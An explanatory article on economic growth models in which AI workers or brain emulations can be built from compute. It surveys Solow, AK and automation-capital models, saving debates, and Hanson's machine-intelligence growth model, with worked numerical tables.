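# Growth models in which AI workers can be built from compute

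## Labour, capital and compute in growth models

A growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's output to the inputs that produce it and traces how both change over time. Economists usually sort the inputs into labour, the work people do, and capital, the machines, buildings and other equipment they use. An economy can add to its capital by investing part of one year's output in equipment for the next. In the standard models, investment cannot add workers, and much of what those models imply about long-run growth follows from this difference between capital and labour. In a smaller family of models, computer hardware running artificial intelligence (AI) can do a worker's job, so an economy can build labour the same way it builds machines.

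### The Solow model

The usual starting point is the model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. It rests on a production function, a formula for the output that any combination of inputs will yield. In a common version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas,

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K capital, L human labour and A productivity, a catch-all for technology and know-how. The exponent α, between zero and one, sets how strongly output responds to capital. One third is a typical value for rich countries.

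The two exponents add up to one, so the function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) defend this assumption by imagining a doubled earth, with twice the labour and capital, which would presumably produce twice as much. Increasing only one input has diminishing returns. If α is one third, doubling capital while labour stays fixed raises output by only 26%, and raising it another 26% requires doubling capital again.

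Capital builds up through saving and runs down through wear, or depreciation. If society saves and invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, then

yearly change in K = sY − dK

An example economy has 100 workers and 100 machines, with A equal to 1, so output starts at 100. A machine costs one unit of output. The economy saves 20% of output, 5% of the machines wear out each year, and the number of workers never changes.

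| Year | Machines | Output | Yearly saving | Yearly wear | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 252 | 136 | 27.2 | 12.6 | 1.9% |
| 25 | 443 | 164 | 32.8 | 22.1 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 636 | 185 | 37.1 | 31.8 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 768 | 197 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 0.05% |
| Limit | 800 | 200 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0% |

Wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, while saving rises in proportion to output, which grows more slowly. At 800 machines, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. A higher saving rate only delays this. At a rate of 40%, the limit on output rises from 200 to about 283, and growth stops there.

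Now suppose that the number of workers had risen in step with the machines. There would always have been one machine per worker, output would have kept pace with both, and capital and output would have gone on growing at 15% a year, the rate at which capital grew at the start. The fixed supply of workers is what turns accumulation into stagnation. (The calculation leaves out what the extra workers would cost, and a model of buildable workers has to put that back in.)

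### Technology and two regularities

With labour fixed, lasting growth in income per person must come from productivity, A. If productivity in the example rose by 1.33% a year, output would eventually grow by 2% a year. Productivity would contribute 1.33 points of that directly, and the other 0.67 would come from the additional machines that higher output pays for. In general, the long-run growth rate is the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α.

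Two regularities have shaped growth theory since Nicholas Kaldor described them in 1957. Output per person in industrial economies grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to human workers, also stays roughly constant. The Solow model with steady technical progress reproduces both. If firms compete for workers and machines, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, labour's share then equals 1 − α however much capital there is.

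The first regularity has held up well in the United States. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts growth there at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The chart of average income in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stays close to a 2% line from 1870 on, except during the Great Depression and the wartime rebound.

The labour share has been less stable. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers*, a Popular Information newsletter article that draws on official data. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 53.0%, the lowest level in a series that starts in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Yet output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, exactly its average since 1947. In nearly all the models, buildable workers should both raise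 the growth rate and lower the labour share. The economist William Nordhaus, whose tests Trammell and Korinek describe, looked for a rising growth rate alongside a rising capital share. So far only the capital share has risen, and a falling labour share alone is weak evidence that machines have begun to drive growth by themselves.

Steady growth is a recent pattern. Over the last 10,000 years the growth of world output accelerated. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this was partly because higher output led to a larger population for most of that time, so labour grew with output, as capital did. The demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as countries grew richer, ended this pattern. On this account, AI workers would make labour grow with output again.

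### How easily machines replace workers

Whether capital can drive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 2%, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody wants more of one without the other. Economists call two inputs gross substitutes if their elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one.

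A more general production function makes the elasticity, ε, explicit:

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

The Cobb-Douglas function is the borderline case, ε = 1. In the table, workers and machine owners each start with half of all income, and the number of machines then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output rises by a factor of | Labour share afterwards |
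|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.5, adding machines can at most double output, and nearly all income eventually goes to the scarce workers. If it is 2, output eventually becomes almost proportional to capital. Saving alone can then keep the economy growing, provided that investment exceeds depreciation, while the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

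Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude from existing estimates, in a revised edition of their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is at present no higher than one. Their central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. If the elasticity is below one, accumulating machines should have raised the labour share, but that share has fallen, most of all in the industries that automated most. A plausible reading is that automation changes which jobs machines can do, rather than only adding more machines of the old kind.

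### Three shapes of growth

Forecasts of "explosive" growth mix up several different patterns. All three economies below start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 5% a year. In the exponential case, the rate stays at 5%. In the faster-than-exponential case, the rate rises by 5% of its value each year, so it is about 5.25% after the first year. In the finite-time case, the rate rises in proportion to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

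| Year | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Finite-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 | 133 | 133 |
| 10 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 15 | 212 | 306 | 400 |
| 19 | 259 | 488 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 272 | 557 | infinite |
| 40 | 739 | about 59,500 | no value |

Trammell and Korinek call the middle path a Type I growth explosion and the last a Type II. Physics rules out infinite output and, they add, eternal exponential growth. A real economy could follow one of these curves only until something such as land or energy held it back. Davidson uses "explosive" differently, for any growth of world output above 30% a year. The finite-time economy crosses that threshold in year 17 and the middle one in year 36, while the exponential one never does. After five years the two accelerating economies are level and only 4% ahead of the exponential one, so early data would do little to distinguish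 the three.

### Compute and the digital worker

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the trained model, for example to plan a trip or write software.

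Training and inference both use compute. Bengio and colleagues use the word for hardware, software and data centres together, but a growth model needs a quantity, so in this literature compute usually means computing capacity, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or operations per second (FLOP/s). *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, uses the Nvidia H100, a leading training chip at the time. The chip cost about $30,000 and performed around 10^15 operations per second.

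The economics of AI labour depend on the difference between training and inference. Training is a fixed cost, because it produces a file of weights, and any number of machines can run copies of that file without repeating the training. Inference is a recurring cost, because every copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it works. The owner of a trained model who wants a second copy needs only the hardware to run it on, whereas an employer who wants a second accountant has to find another person who has spent years learning the trade.

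The chips used to train a model can also run copies of it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that these chips could run "millions" of copies at once. The number depends heavily on how much computation each task takes. If a model has to reason a hundred times longer, the same chips do a hundredth of the work. The number of copies can also be misleading because a copy may not work at human speed. Amodei put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of a human, so one copy might do the work of many people, but Ord warns that a model that depends on long reasoning could be slower than a person.

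For this reason it is better to count digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does the work of one human worker, however many copies or chips that takes. If Q is the compute available for inference and c the compute that one digital worker needs, the economy has Q/c of them, and in the simplest case the production function becomes

Y = A K^α (L + Q/c)^(1−α)

This version makes the strong assumption that human and digital workers are perfect substitutes. Much work is physical, and Jones notes that AI would also need advanced robots to do it.

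### Where the models part

The new term makes labour an accumulable factor, meaning that society can increase it by investing output, so the diminishing returns that stopped growth in the 100-worker economy need no longer apply. Robin Hanson modelled this idea in 2001. Economists disagree about what follows from it. Some argue that growth comes to depend on saving, because output is then proportional to a stock of capital that investment can enlarge without limit (an AK model). Others argue that output can grow only as fast as compute, so its rate of growth depends on the supply and price of computing hardware. If digital workers also do research, output in some models approaches infinity at a definite date (a finite-time singularity). Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, find that growth accelerates very slowly, because "weak links", the tasks that improve least, hold back the rest of production.

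Much of the dispute comes down to a handful of questions:

- How fast could machines, including the factories that make chips and robots, reproduce themselves?
- How much compute does a digital worker need, and what does it cost next to a human wage?
- How much compute will go into training better models, and how much into running the workers that already exist?
- As ideas get harder to find, does extra research still pay off enough for growth to run away?
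- When would land, energy or raw materials begin to hold output back?
- Do human wages rise with output, or do they fall towards the cost of running a digital worker?

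## The view that buildable workers make growth depend on saving

In the 100-worker economy, a higher saving rate raised the level at which output stopped growing, but growth stopped all the same. If firms can build workers, the saving rate helps to set the long-run growth rate itself. Trammell and Korinek give the simplest version of the argument, in which machines can do everything that people do. Output is then a sum:

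Y = AK + BL

Here B is the yearly output of one human worker. A, which stood for general productivity in the Solow model, is now the yearly output of one unit of capital working without people. If building a machine takes one unit of output, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

### Growth without diminishing returns

Society still invests a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the machines still wears out each year. Dividing the yearly change in K by K gives

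growth rate of K = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term is saving from human output. It shrinks as K grows because L is fixed, so the growth rate settles at sA − d. The rate doesn't fall to zero, because the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. Output ends up growing at the same rate, since machines produce nearly all of it.

Suppose people produce 100 units a year, the economy starts with 20 machines, A is 0.5, d is 0.1 and society saves 40% of output.

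| Year | Machines | Output | Growth over the next year | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 110 | 19.1% | 91% |
| 10 | 689 | 445 | 12.2% | 22% |
| 20 | 2,426 | 1,313 | 10.8% | 8% |
| 30 | 6,929 | 3,564 | 10.3% | 3% |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 10.0% | 0% |

At a saving rate of 80%, growth would settle at 30% a year, the threshold above which Davidson calls growth explosive. People would then consume a fifth of output instead of three fifths. But if two economies started with the same output and grew at these settled rates, the one that saved more would be consuming more within seven years.

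If A is 0.5, a machine earns back half its cost every year, before wear. With 40% saving and 10% wear, growth continues only if A exceeds 0.25. Below that, saving cannot keep up with wear and the stock of machines levels off, as in the Solow model. How high A could go depends on how quickly factories could copy themselves.

Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise, because inventors profit most from making workers more productive while labour is the scarce input, but from improving machines once machines can replace workers. If A starts at 0.5 and improves by 3% a year, then at 40% saving the growth rate from machines alone rises from 10% to 17% after ten years, 26% after twenty and 39% after thirty. Growth is then faster than exponential, but output stays finite at every date.

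Saving can sustain growth even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, output per machine falls as machines accumulate, but towards a floor above zero. In an economy where capital starts with a third of all income, that floor is 33% of the initial output per machine if people and machines are perfect substitutes, 25% at an elasticity of 5, 11% at 2 and only 0.1% at 1.2. If the elasticity is barely above one, saving will therefore not exceed depreciation until machines have become far more productive.

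### Robots that need equipment

A robot bricklayer needs bricks and a mixer just as a human one does. Prettner (2019), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, therefore added a second kind of capital to a standard model. Ordinary equipment, K, works alongside labour, while automation capital, P, replaces it:

Y = K^α (L + P)^(1−α)

Adding only equipment or only automation capital brings diminishing returns, but adding both together does not, because their exponents sum to one. Once automation capital is much larger than the human workforce, output is proportional to total capital, and Prettner concluded that growth could continue forever without technological progress. The growth rate depends on how savers divide their money between equipment and automation. With α at one third, growth is fastest when two thirds of saving goes into automation, which yields 0.53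 units of output per unit of capital. If only a tenth does, the yield is 0.21, which is too low to sustain growth with a saving rate of 40% and depreciation of 10%.

Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, found a flaw in Prettner's model. Savers can hold either kind of capital, so both kinds must earn the same return, and the split of saving between them can't be set freely. They argue that this error invalidates the model's main findings, including an estimate that automation explains about 14% of the fall in the US labour share. In their calculations, the model greatly overstates that fall.

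The growth mechanism still works after the correction. When human labour has become negligible, the two returns are equal exactly when a share 1 − α of capital is in automation. This split also maximises growth, and savers looking for the best return would reach it on their own. But the correction undermines Prettner's numbers and makes the model less useful as an account of the past fifty years.

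### When building a robot starts to pay

Trammell and Korinek use a similar model, with equal returns built in, to argue that full automation does not need a breakthrough in AI. Let one unit of capital, spent on robots, do the work of θ people, so that a robot equal to one worker costs 1/θ. At first all capital is equipment. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. Spent on robots instead, it adds θ workers, each worth (1 − α)Y/L. Robots are the better investment once

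K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1 − α)

If α is one third and a robot costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. At that point labour as a whole earns twice as much as equipment, so one worker earns as much as $1 million of equipment. If equipment returns 12% a year, the worker's wage is $120,000, and an employer is indifferent between hiring a worker and renting a robot.

Ordinary growth moves an economy towards this threshold, because capital per worker and wages rise while the robot's cost stays the same. An economy with $250,000 of capital per worker, growing at 2% a year, would reach it in 35 years even if nobody improved the robot. Trammell and Korinek trace the idea that high wages encourage automation to the historian John Habakkuk in 1962. They infer that if anyone can build machines able to do all work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines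 profitable.

"Eventually" can mean many decades. Suppose an economy saves 20% of output, loses 5% of its capital to wear and has been growing at 2% a year through steady technical progress. If it crosses the threshold and the cost of robots never falls, the same equations give growth of 2.0% in the year of crossing, 2.9% fifty years later and 5.7% after a century. Robots stop the return on capital from falling as capital outgrows the workforce, but they do not raise it, and at about 12% it is too low for machines alone to drive growth. A tenfold drop in the cost of a robot, to $100,000, would raise the return to about 54%, close to the A of 0.5 in the first example. An economy can therefore begin automating without a breakthrough, but to grow rapidly soon afterwards it needs robots to become much cheaper.

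### Automating only the making of machines

Accumulation can be rapid even if machines cannot do every job. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that income per person can grow without limit, and without technical progress, if robots can take over the industries that make machines and robots. Some consumer goods, such as live music or hand-made pottery, can still require human labor.

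The crucial requirement is that robots can reproduce themselves at a finite cost. In one of Ray and Mookherjee's examples, a unit of work in the robot industry yields at most two units of robot services, however much machinery supports it. If a robot does a fraction ν of a person's work, a robot assigned to making robots yields at most 2ν robots. When ν is above one half, the robot population can sustain itself. At one half or below, each generation of robots can't replace itself, so nobody builds any and growth dies out, as in the Solow model. A robot 60% as capable as a person would meet the requirement, so it is weaker than requiring human-level AI. The requirement holds automatically if machinery and work are easier to substitute for each other in the robot industry, with an elasticity of substitution of one or more.

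If making robots still requires some human work, robot prices rise with wages and automation slows. The condition is therefore that no step in the chain, from components to maintenance, requires human work.

People's gains from self-reproducing machinery depend on how consumer goods are made. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machines alone build machines, while consumer goods need both capital and labour under a Cobb-Douglas function. With A at 0.5, saving at 40% and wear at 10%, capital grows by 10% a year. Consumption grows only a third as fast, at about 3.3%, and workers keep a constant share of income. If capital and labour are gross complements in consumer goods, consumption can grow no faster than workers' productivity, however many machines the economy has.

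Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because the constant labour share depends on an elasticity of exactly one. The case still suggests looking for early signs in capital-goods industries, which could begin to expand by themselves while the rest of the economy looked normal. One of the two has examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment up to 2025 and found little evidence of such expansion.

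### Who saves when wages fall

So far the saving rate has been fixed. But part of an economy's investment comes from wages, and if machines replace workers, the workers have less to save. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) modeled this problem in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*. In their model, people live for two periods. The young earn an unskilled wage and save half of it, investing it in machines and their own skills. The old live on the proceeds and spend everything. Machines replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more valuable. Sachs and Kotlikoff then introduced an unexpected tenfold increase in the machines' productivity.

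| | Before | At the improvement | One period later | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |

When the machines improve, output nearly triples and then loses most of the gain. The young earn less, so they save less. The next generation inherits about a third fewer machines, and the one after that has only half as many as before the improvement. Only people who had already saved when the machines improved are better off. Every later generation is worse off over its lifetime than those before the improvement, even though total output is a quarter higher.

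In *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, Gasteiger and Prettner (2022) find no long-run growth even though production in their model has the AK form, with no diminishing returns to capital. Investment in the model comes only from wages, which automation holds down. The technology could support endless growth, but the income from it is not reinvested. Prettner's earlier model, by contrast, allowed perpetual growth.

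The objection is vulnerable because it depends on that condition. In a model of this kind, retirees consume all their wealth, so profits from machines are never reinvested in new ones. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that doubling robot productivity lowers wages, and therefore saving, by 29% when capital's exponent is one third. But they noted that a falling labour share would probably matter little if a single household lived forever and received both labour and capital income. In a richer version of the model, people still make some goods that robots cannot, and the price of those goods can rise as robots produce more. Better robots then reduce welfare only up to a threshold, beyond which the economy may grow indefinitely.

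A government can also supply the missing saving. In another run of the model, Sachs and Kotlikoff had the government take some machinery from the old when they received their windfall, keep it invested and pay the returns to the young. Every generation was then better off.

Trammell and Korinek's answer relies on the Euler equation, the condition under which a household cannot gain by shifting a little consumption from one year to another. When machines earn a constant return A and wear out at the rate d, it implies

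growth rate of consumption = (A − d − δ)/η

where δ measures impatience and η the dislike of uneven consumption over time. With A at 0.5, d at 0.1, δ at 0.02 and η at 2, consumption grows by 19% a year, which requires saving 58% of output. With η at 4, growth is 9.5% and saving 39%. Saving is now a response to high returns, so it does not simply collapse. If A keeps rising, the growth of consumption keeps rising too. To prevent this, people would have to become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer, and fast enough to cancel the rising return.

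This reply assumes a household that plans without an end date. In the two-period models, each person meets a similar condition over their own life, but the next generation starts with only its wages. So the two sides disagree about whether the owners of machines pass wealth on.

Ray and Mookherjee show that growth can continue even if some households save nothing, as long as others are patient enough, or care enough about their descendants, to keep investing at the lowest return that self-reproducing machines allow. Trammell and Korinek cite Andrew Berg and colleagues, who emphasise that people living mainly on wages now save a smaller share of their income than people living mainly on capital. Moving income from workers to owners could therefore raise total saving. The stagnation result is a sound warning about an economy of retirees who spend everything, but a poor default assumption for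 one in which firms and wealthy families reinvest.

### When automation finances itself

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, restate the disagreement as an accounting test. They treat artificial labour as a stock that does workers' jobs but belongs to owners, who can reinvest the income it earns. "Automation breakaway" occurs when saving out of the income from capital and artificial labour covers the whole cost of maintaining the automated system and extending it to new tasks, so that workers no longer need to save.

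Suppose that maintenance takes 20% of output, extending automation takes another 5%, and owners save 40% of what they receive. Automation finances itself once owners receive 62.5% of all income. If ordinary capital earns a third of income, that happens when artificial workers earn about 44% of the combined income of human and artificial labour. At a saving rate of 25%, owners would need to receive all income, and at any lower rate automation could never finance itself. Retirees in the two-period models save nothing from their capital, so automation cannot finance itself in those models, however good the machines are. Edhan and Hellman assume the saving rates rather than estimate them, so economists would still have to measure the quantities in their condition to learn whether a real economy meets it.

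An economy can pass the test while many tasks still need people, and a highly automated economy can still depend on workers' savings. An economy that passes may later fail if the cost of automating further tasks rises faster than owners' saving.

Automation can help finance itself even while it reduces output. Suppose automating a few more tasks lowers output from 100 to 98 but raises the owners' share from 60% to 66%. Owners who save 40% of their income then save 25.9 instead of 24.0. If the extra 1.9 covers the increased cost of automating further, the process continues. This also weakens the link between growth and saving, because owners may be able to pay for more automation that does not make the economy richer.

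Workers' saving shrinks only if artificial workers are close enough substitutes for human ones. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding artificial workers while other inputs stay fixed lowers total human labour income only if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human workers is above 1/α, which is 3 when α is one third. In that case, at elasticities between 1 and 3, the two are gross substitutes, but human labour income still rises and workers can save more. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model with workers and retirees, where better AI lowers wages only at an elasticity well above standard estimates. But those estimates come from economies that still need people for most work, and the case for saving-driven growth concerns machines that would be much closer substitutes.

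## Early models of machine intelligence and brain emulation

Economists argued about machines that replace workers long before they had growth models. The English economist David Ricardo at first expected workers to gain from machinery as much as landlords and capitalists would, because goods would become cheaper and demand for labour would not fall. In 1821 he changed his mind and wrote that replacing labour with machinery often harms workers. He explained that he had wrongly assumed that whatever raises a country's net income, meaning rent and profit, also raises its gross income, which includes wages.

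Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, took a more hopeful view in 1960. According to Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), Simon argued from comparative advantage that people and machines should each do the work at which they are relatively better, since their mental strengths differ. People then keep some tasks even if machines outperform them at everything, because the machines have more valuable things to do. But this is reassuring only while machines are scarce, because if investors can build another machine whenever a job pays for one, people keep that job only by working for no more than the machine costs.

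Paul Samuelson's *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) supports Ricardo with a proof that uses a robot that lasts one period and does exactly the work of one man. If population adjusts to keep wages at subsistence, as Ricardo assumed, introducing the robot raises rent and interest, but population shrinks and total wages fall by more than rent and interest rise, so output falls. Samuelson compared levels of output, not rates of growth. Hoon's *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (2019) puts the same robot into a model whose savers plan over an infinite horizon. That economy doesn't grow until the robot is introduced, after which consumption grows at a constant rate without further technical progress, by the same mechanism as in Prettner's model.

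In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist who had trained in physics and worked in AI research, took up two questions that none of this work had answered. He asked when investors would start to build such machines, and how fast an economy would grow if the machines kept getting cheaper.

### Hanson's model

Hanson at first argued, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), that no single technology was likely to speed up growth dramatically, because production needs many inputs, including land, energy, specialised staff and regulatory approval, and greatly improving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. To avoid this, a technology would have to raise the return on nearly every kind of investment, including the worst project that anyone still funds. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (September 1998), Hanson announced a first draft of a model of a technology that might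 do so. The technology is a machine that can do people's work, which nearly every kind of production uses.

The full version followed in 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives computers two roles. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while machine workers take their place:

Y = A K^α (L + U)^μ M^γ

L is human labour, U is the number of machine workers, and M is the stock of ordinary computers. K is all other capital, including education and training, so labour's exponent μ can be much smaller than the two thirds in the Solow model. Machine workers and ordinary computers run on the same hardware, at a price p per unit. The model assumes that nothing wears out and that new equipment is ready for use at once.

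The results depend on two further assumptions. The first is that the exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose this to rule out runaway growth and keep the estimates conservative. This assumption conflicts with the doubled-earth argument for constant returns, unless the exponents sum to less than one because they leave out an input that nobody can build, such as land. The second assumption is that p falls at a constant rate f, for reasons outside the model.

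Falling prices affect the decision to buy. The owner of a computer gives up the interest on the purchase price, at a rate r, and also loses money as newer machines become cheaper. A computer is worth buying only if

yearly earnings = (r + f) × p

Economists call the right-hand side the user cost. If computer prices halve every two years, f is 34.7% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two). With interest at 6%, a $100,000 computer must earn about $41,000 a year, compared with $6,000 if computer prices were constant.

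Investors start building machine workers when the human wage reaches the user cost of a computer that can do the job. If the wage is $41,000 and a computer with human abilities costs $100 million, nobody buys one at first, because its user cost is $41 million a year. After twenty years, the price has halved ten times to about $98,000, and the user cost is just under $40,000 a year. The computer could do the job from the start, so the model has no date of invention, only a date when machine workers become profitable. From then on, investors keep adding machine workers until a worker of either kind earns no more than the user cost, and wages fall along with computer prices.

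### From 4.3% to 45%

The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of A, here called a, plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent. Hanson assumes a constant interest rate during steady growth, which requires ordinary capital to grow as fast as output. Computers grow faster, at g + f, because the same spending buys more of them each year. As long as all workers are human, labour grows at the rate of the population, n, and the accounting gives

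g = (a + μn + γf) / (1 − α − γ)

Once machine workers greatly outnumber people, the workforce also grows at g + f:

g = (a + (μ + γ)f) / (1 − α − μ − γ)

Hanson set μ at 0.25, α at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. In his model, general technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years.

| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator, in % a year | 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7 = 2.07 | 1 + 0.27 × 34.7 = 10.36 |
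| Denominator | 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Output doubles every | 16 years | 18 months |

(The 45% is a rate at an instant. With continuous compounding, output rises by 57% over a full year.)

Machine workers raise labour's contribution to the fraction's numerator from 0.375 points, which came from population growth, to 8.7 points, which come from falling computer prices. They also roughly halve the denominator, because extra output now pays for extra workers as well as extra equipment. Of the 45 points of growth, 22.5 come from more ordinary capital, about 20 from more workers, 1.6 from more ordinary computers and only 1 directly from better general technology.

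The saving rate appears in neither formula. As in the Solow model, and unlike in the AK models, a higher saving rate raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. This difference from the AK models depends on diminishing returns, and the results are sensitive to how strong those are. When Hanson raised all three exponents by 20%, to a total of 0.92, and lowered a to keep growth before the transition at about its old rate, the doubling time after the transition fell to less than six months. If the exponents added up to one, growth would speed up without end.

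### Human jobs, learning and gradual automation

Some customers may pay extra to be served by a person, if only for the status. Hanson allowed for this by letting people keep a fifth of labour's exponent, 0.05 out of 0.25. Output then grows 31% a year and doubles every 27 months. Reserving that share for people therefore slows growth but still leaves it far above the old rate.

Learning by doing has a much larger effect. In this variation, general technology improves with the total output that the economy has ever produced, and computers get cheaper as the total number ever made increases. Hanson chose the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Moving a very small part of labour's exponent from people to machines then transforms the economy:

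| Exponent left to human labour | Doubling time, prices falling from outside | Doubling time, learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | just under 14 years | none: growth keeps accelerating |

Once machines take over 4% of labour's role, the steady state disappears because of feedback. More machine workers mean more computers sold, which makes computers cheaper and so makes still more machine workers profitable. With Hanson's numbers, this feedback multiplies the weight of computers in the formula by nine.

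The result depends on a steep learning curve, which makes it less alarming than it looks. The model attributes the entire historical fall in computer prices to production experience, so each doubling of the number of computers ever made has to cut their price by 46%. If part of the fall came from science that would have advanced anyway, the feedback would be weaker and machines would have to take over more work before runaway growth began.

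The basic model also assumes that machines are equally good at every job, so they enter all jobs at once. In Hanson's next version, there is a continuous range of jobs, all of them necessary, and people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and they take over more jobs as they get cheaper. When a computer does one job, all the jobs that people still do become more valuable. The model can therefore account for both the two centuries in which machines mostly raised wages and a later period in which they lower them.

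Automation in this version is gradual but can still be quick. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times greater in the job at the 75th percentile than in the one at the 25th. The number of computers per person must then rise 27-fold for computers to go from a quarter of all jobs to three quarters. Hanson calculates that this could take four years, in which computer prices fall to a quarter, output per person grows by 22% a year (about 2.4-fold in total), and computers spread to three times as many jobs. Multiplied together, these three factors slightly exceed the 27 required. Because 22% is far above any normal growth rate, the calculation describes a transition already under way, not its beginning.

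### Copying minds

The machine workers in the model could be of any kind, but Hanson had in mind the kind he had described four years before the draft in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994). Engineers might never understand the brain well enough to write an equally capable program, but they might learn to copy it. They would scan a brain in enough detail to record each neuron and its connections, model how each type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the resulting simulation on a computer. If the scan and the neuron models were accurate enough, the simulation would respond as the original person would. Hanson first called such a simulation an upload and later an "em", short for emulation.

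An em would be a digital worker with the skills of a trained adult and no need for childhood or schooling. In the 1994 essay, an uploaded contract lawyer considers making a copy, which could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its fees. Another copy would be worth making as long as its fees exceeded the loan payments plus the least it would accept to live on, so a few willing lawyers could fill the whole profession. This condition for making another copy is the later model's arbitrage condition from the worker's point of view. Hardware production and lending would limit the em population.

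IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article that Hanson wrote in 2008, adds rough costs: many billions of dollars for the first emulation, millions for the first copy and perhaps thousands or less for the millionth. It gives three reasons why growth would speed up:

- Factories could make workers much faster than families and schools can, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate.
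- The cost of making workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing.
- A larger computer industry would improve its products faster.

The 2001 calibration depends mainly on the second reason, and the learning-by-doing variation models the third. The first reason is weaker in the model than in the article. If computer prices never fell, buildable workers would raise growth from 2.9% to 4.3%, an increase of about half.

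The article also explains why emulations might arrive suddenly. Hanson pictures human jobs as a landscape and the abilities of machines as a rising sea. Ordinary software floods the land a little at a time. Emulations would have roughly human strengths at everything, so people's advantage over them would be nearly equal across most jobs. Those jobs would form a wide plateau, and once the sea was level with it, a small further rise would cover most of it.

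*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes such an economy in detail. One em trains for a job and employers copy it a million times, so the cost of training hardly matters, as with trained AI models. Many copies exist for only an hour or a day and end when they finish a task. Ems could also run at very different speeds, typically a thousand times as fast as a human brain. But the hardware needed is roughly proportional to speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed. The faster em gives an employer quicker decisions but no more labour, so Hanson expects speed by itself to add little to growth.

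The growth in the number of machine workers matters more. With the 2001 calibration, the machine workforce grows by 80% a year (45 points for output and 35 for falling prices) and doubles about every ten months. After ten years the economy is 90 times as large and has about 2,900 times as many machine workers, so output per worker has fallen to 1/32 of its starting level. *Researcher returns diminish*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, uses this growth in numbers to argue for a long em era. If half of growth comes from making more ems, the economy doubles twice for every doubling that innovation alone would have produced, so it can grow a great deal before anyone invents something better than an em.

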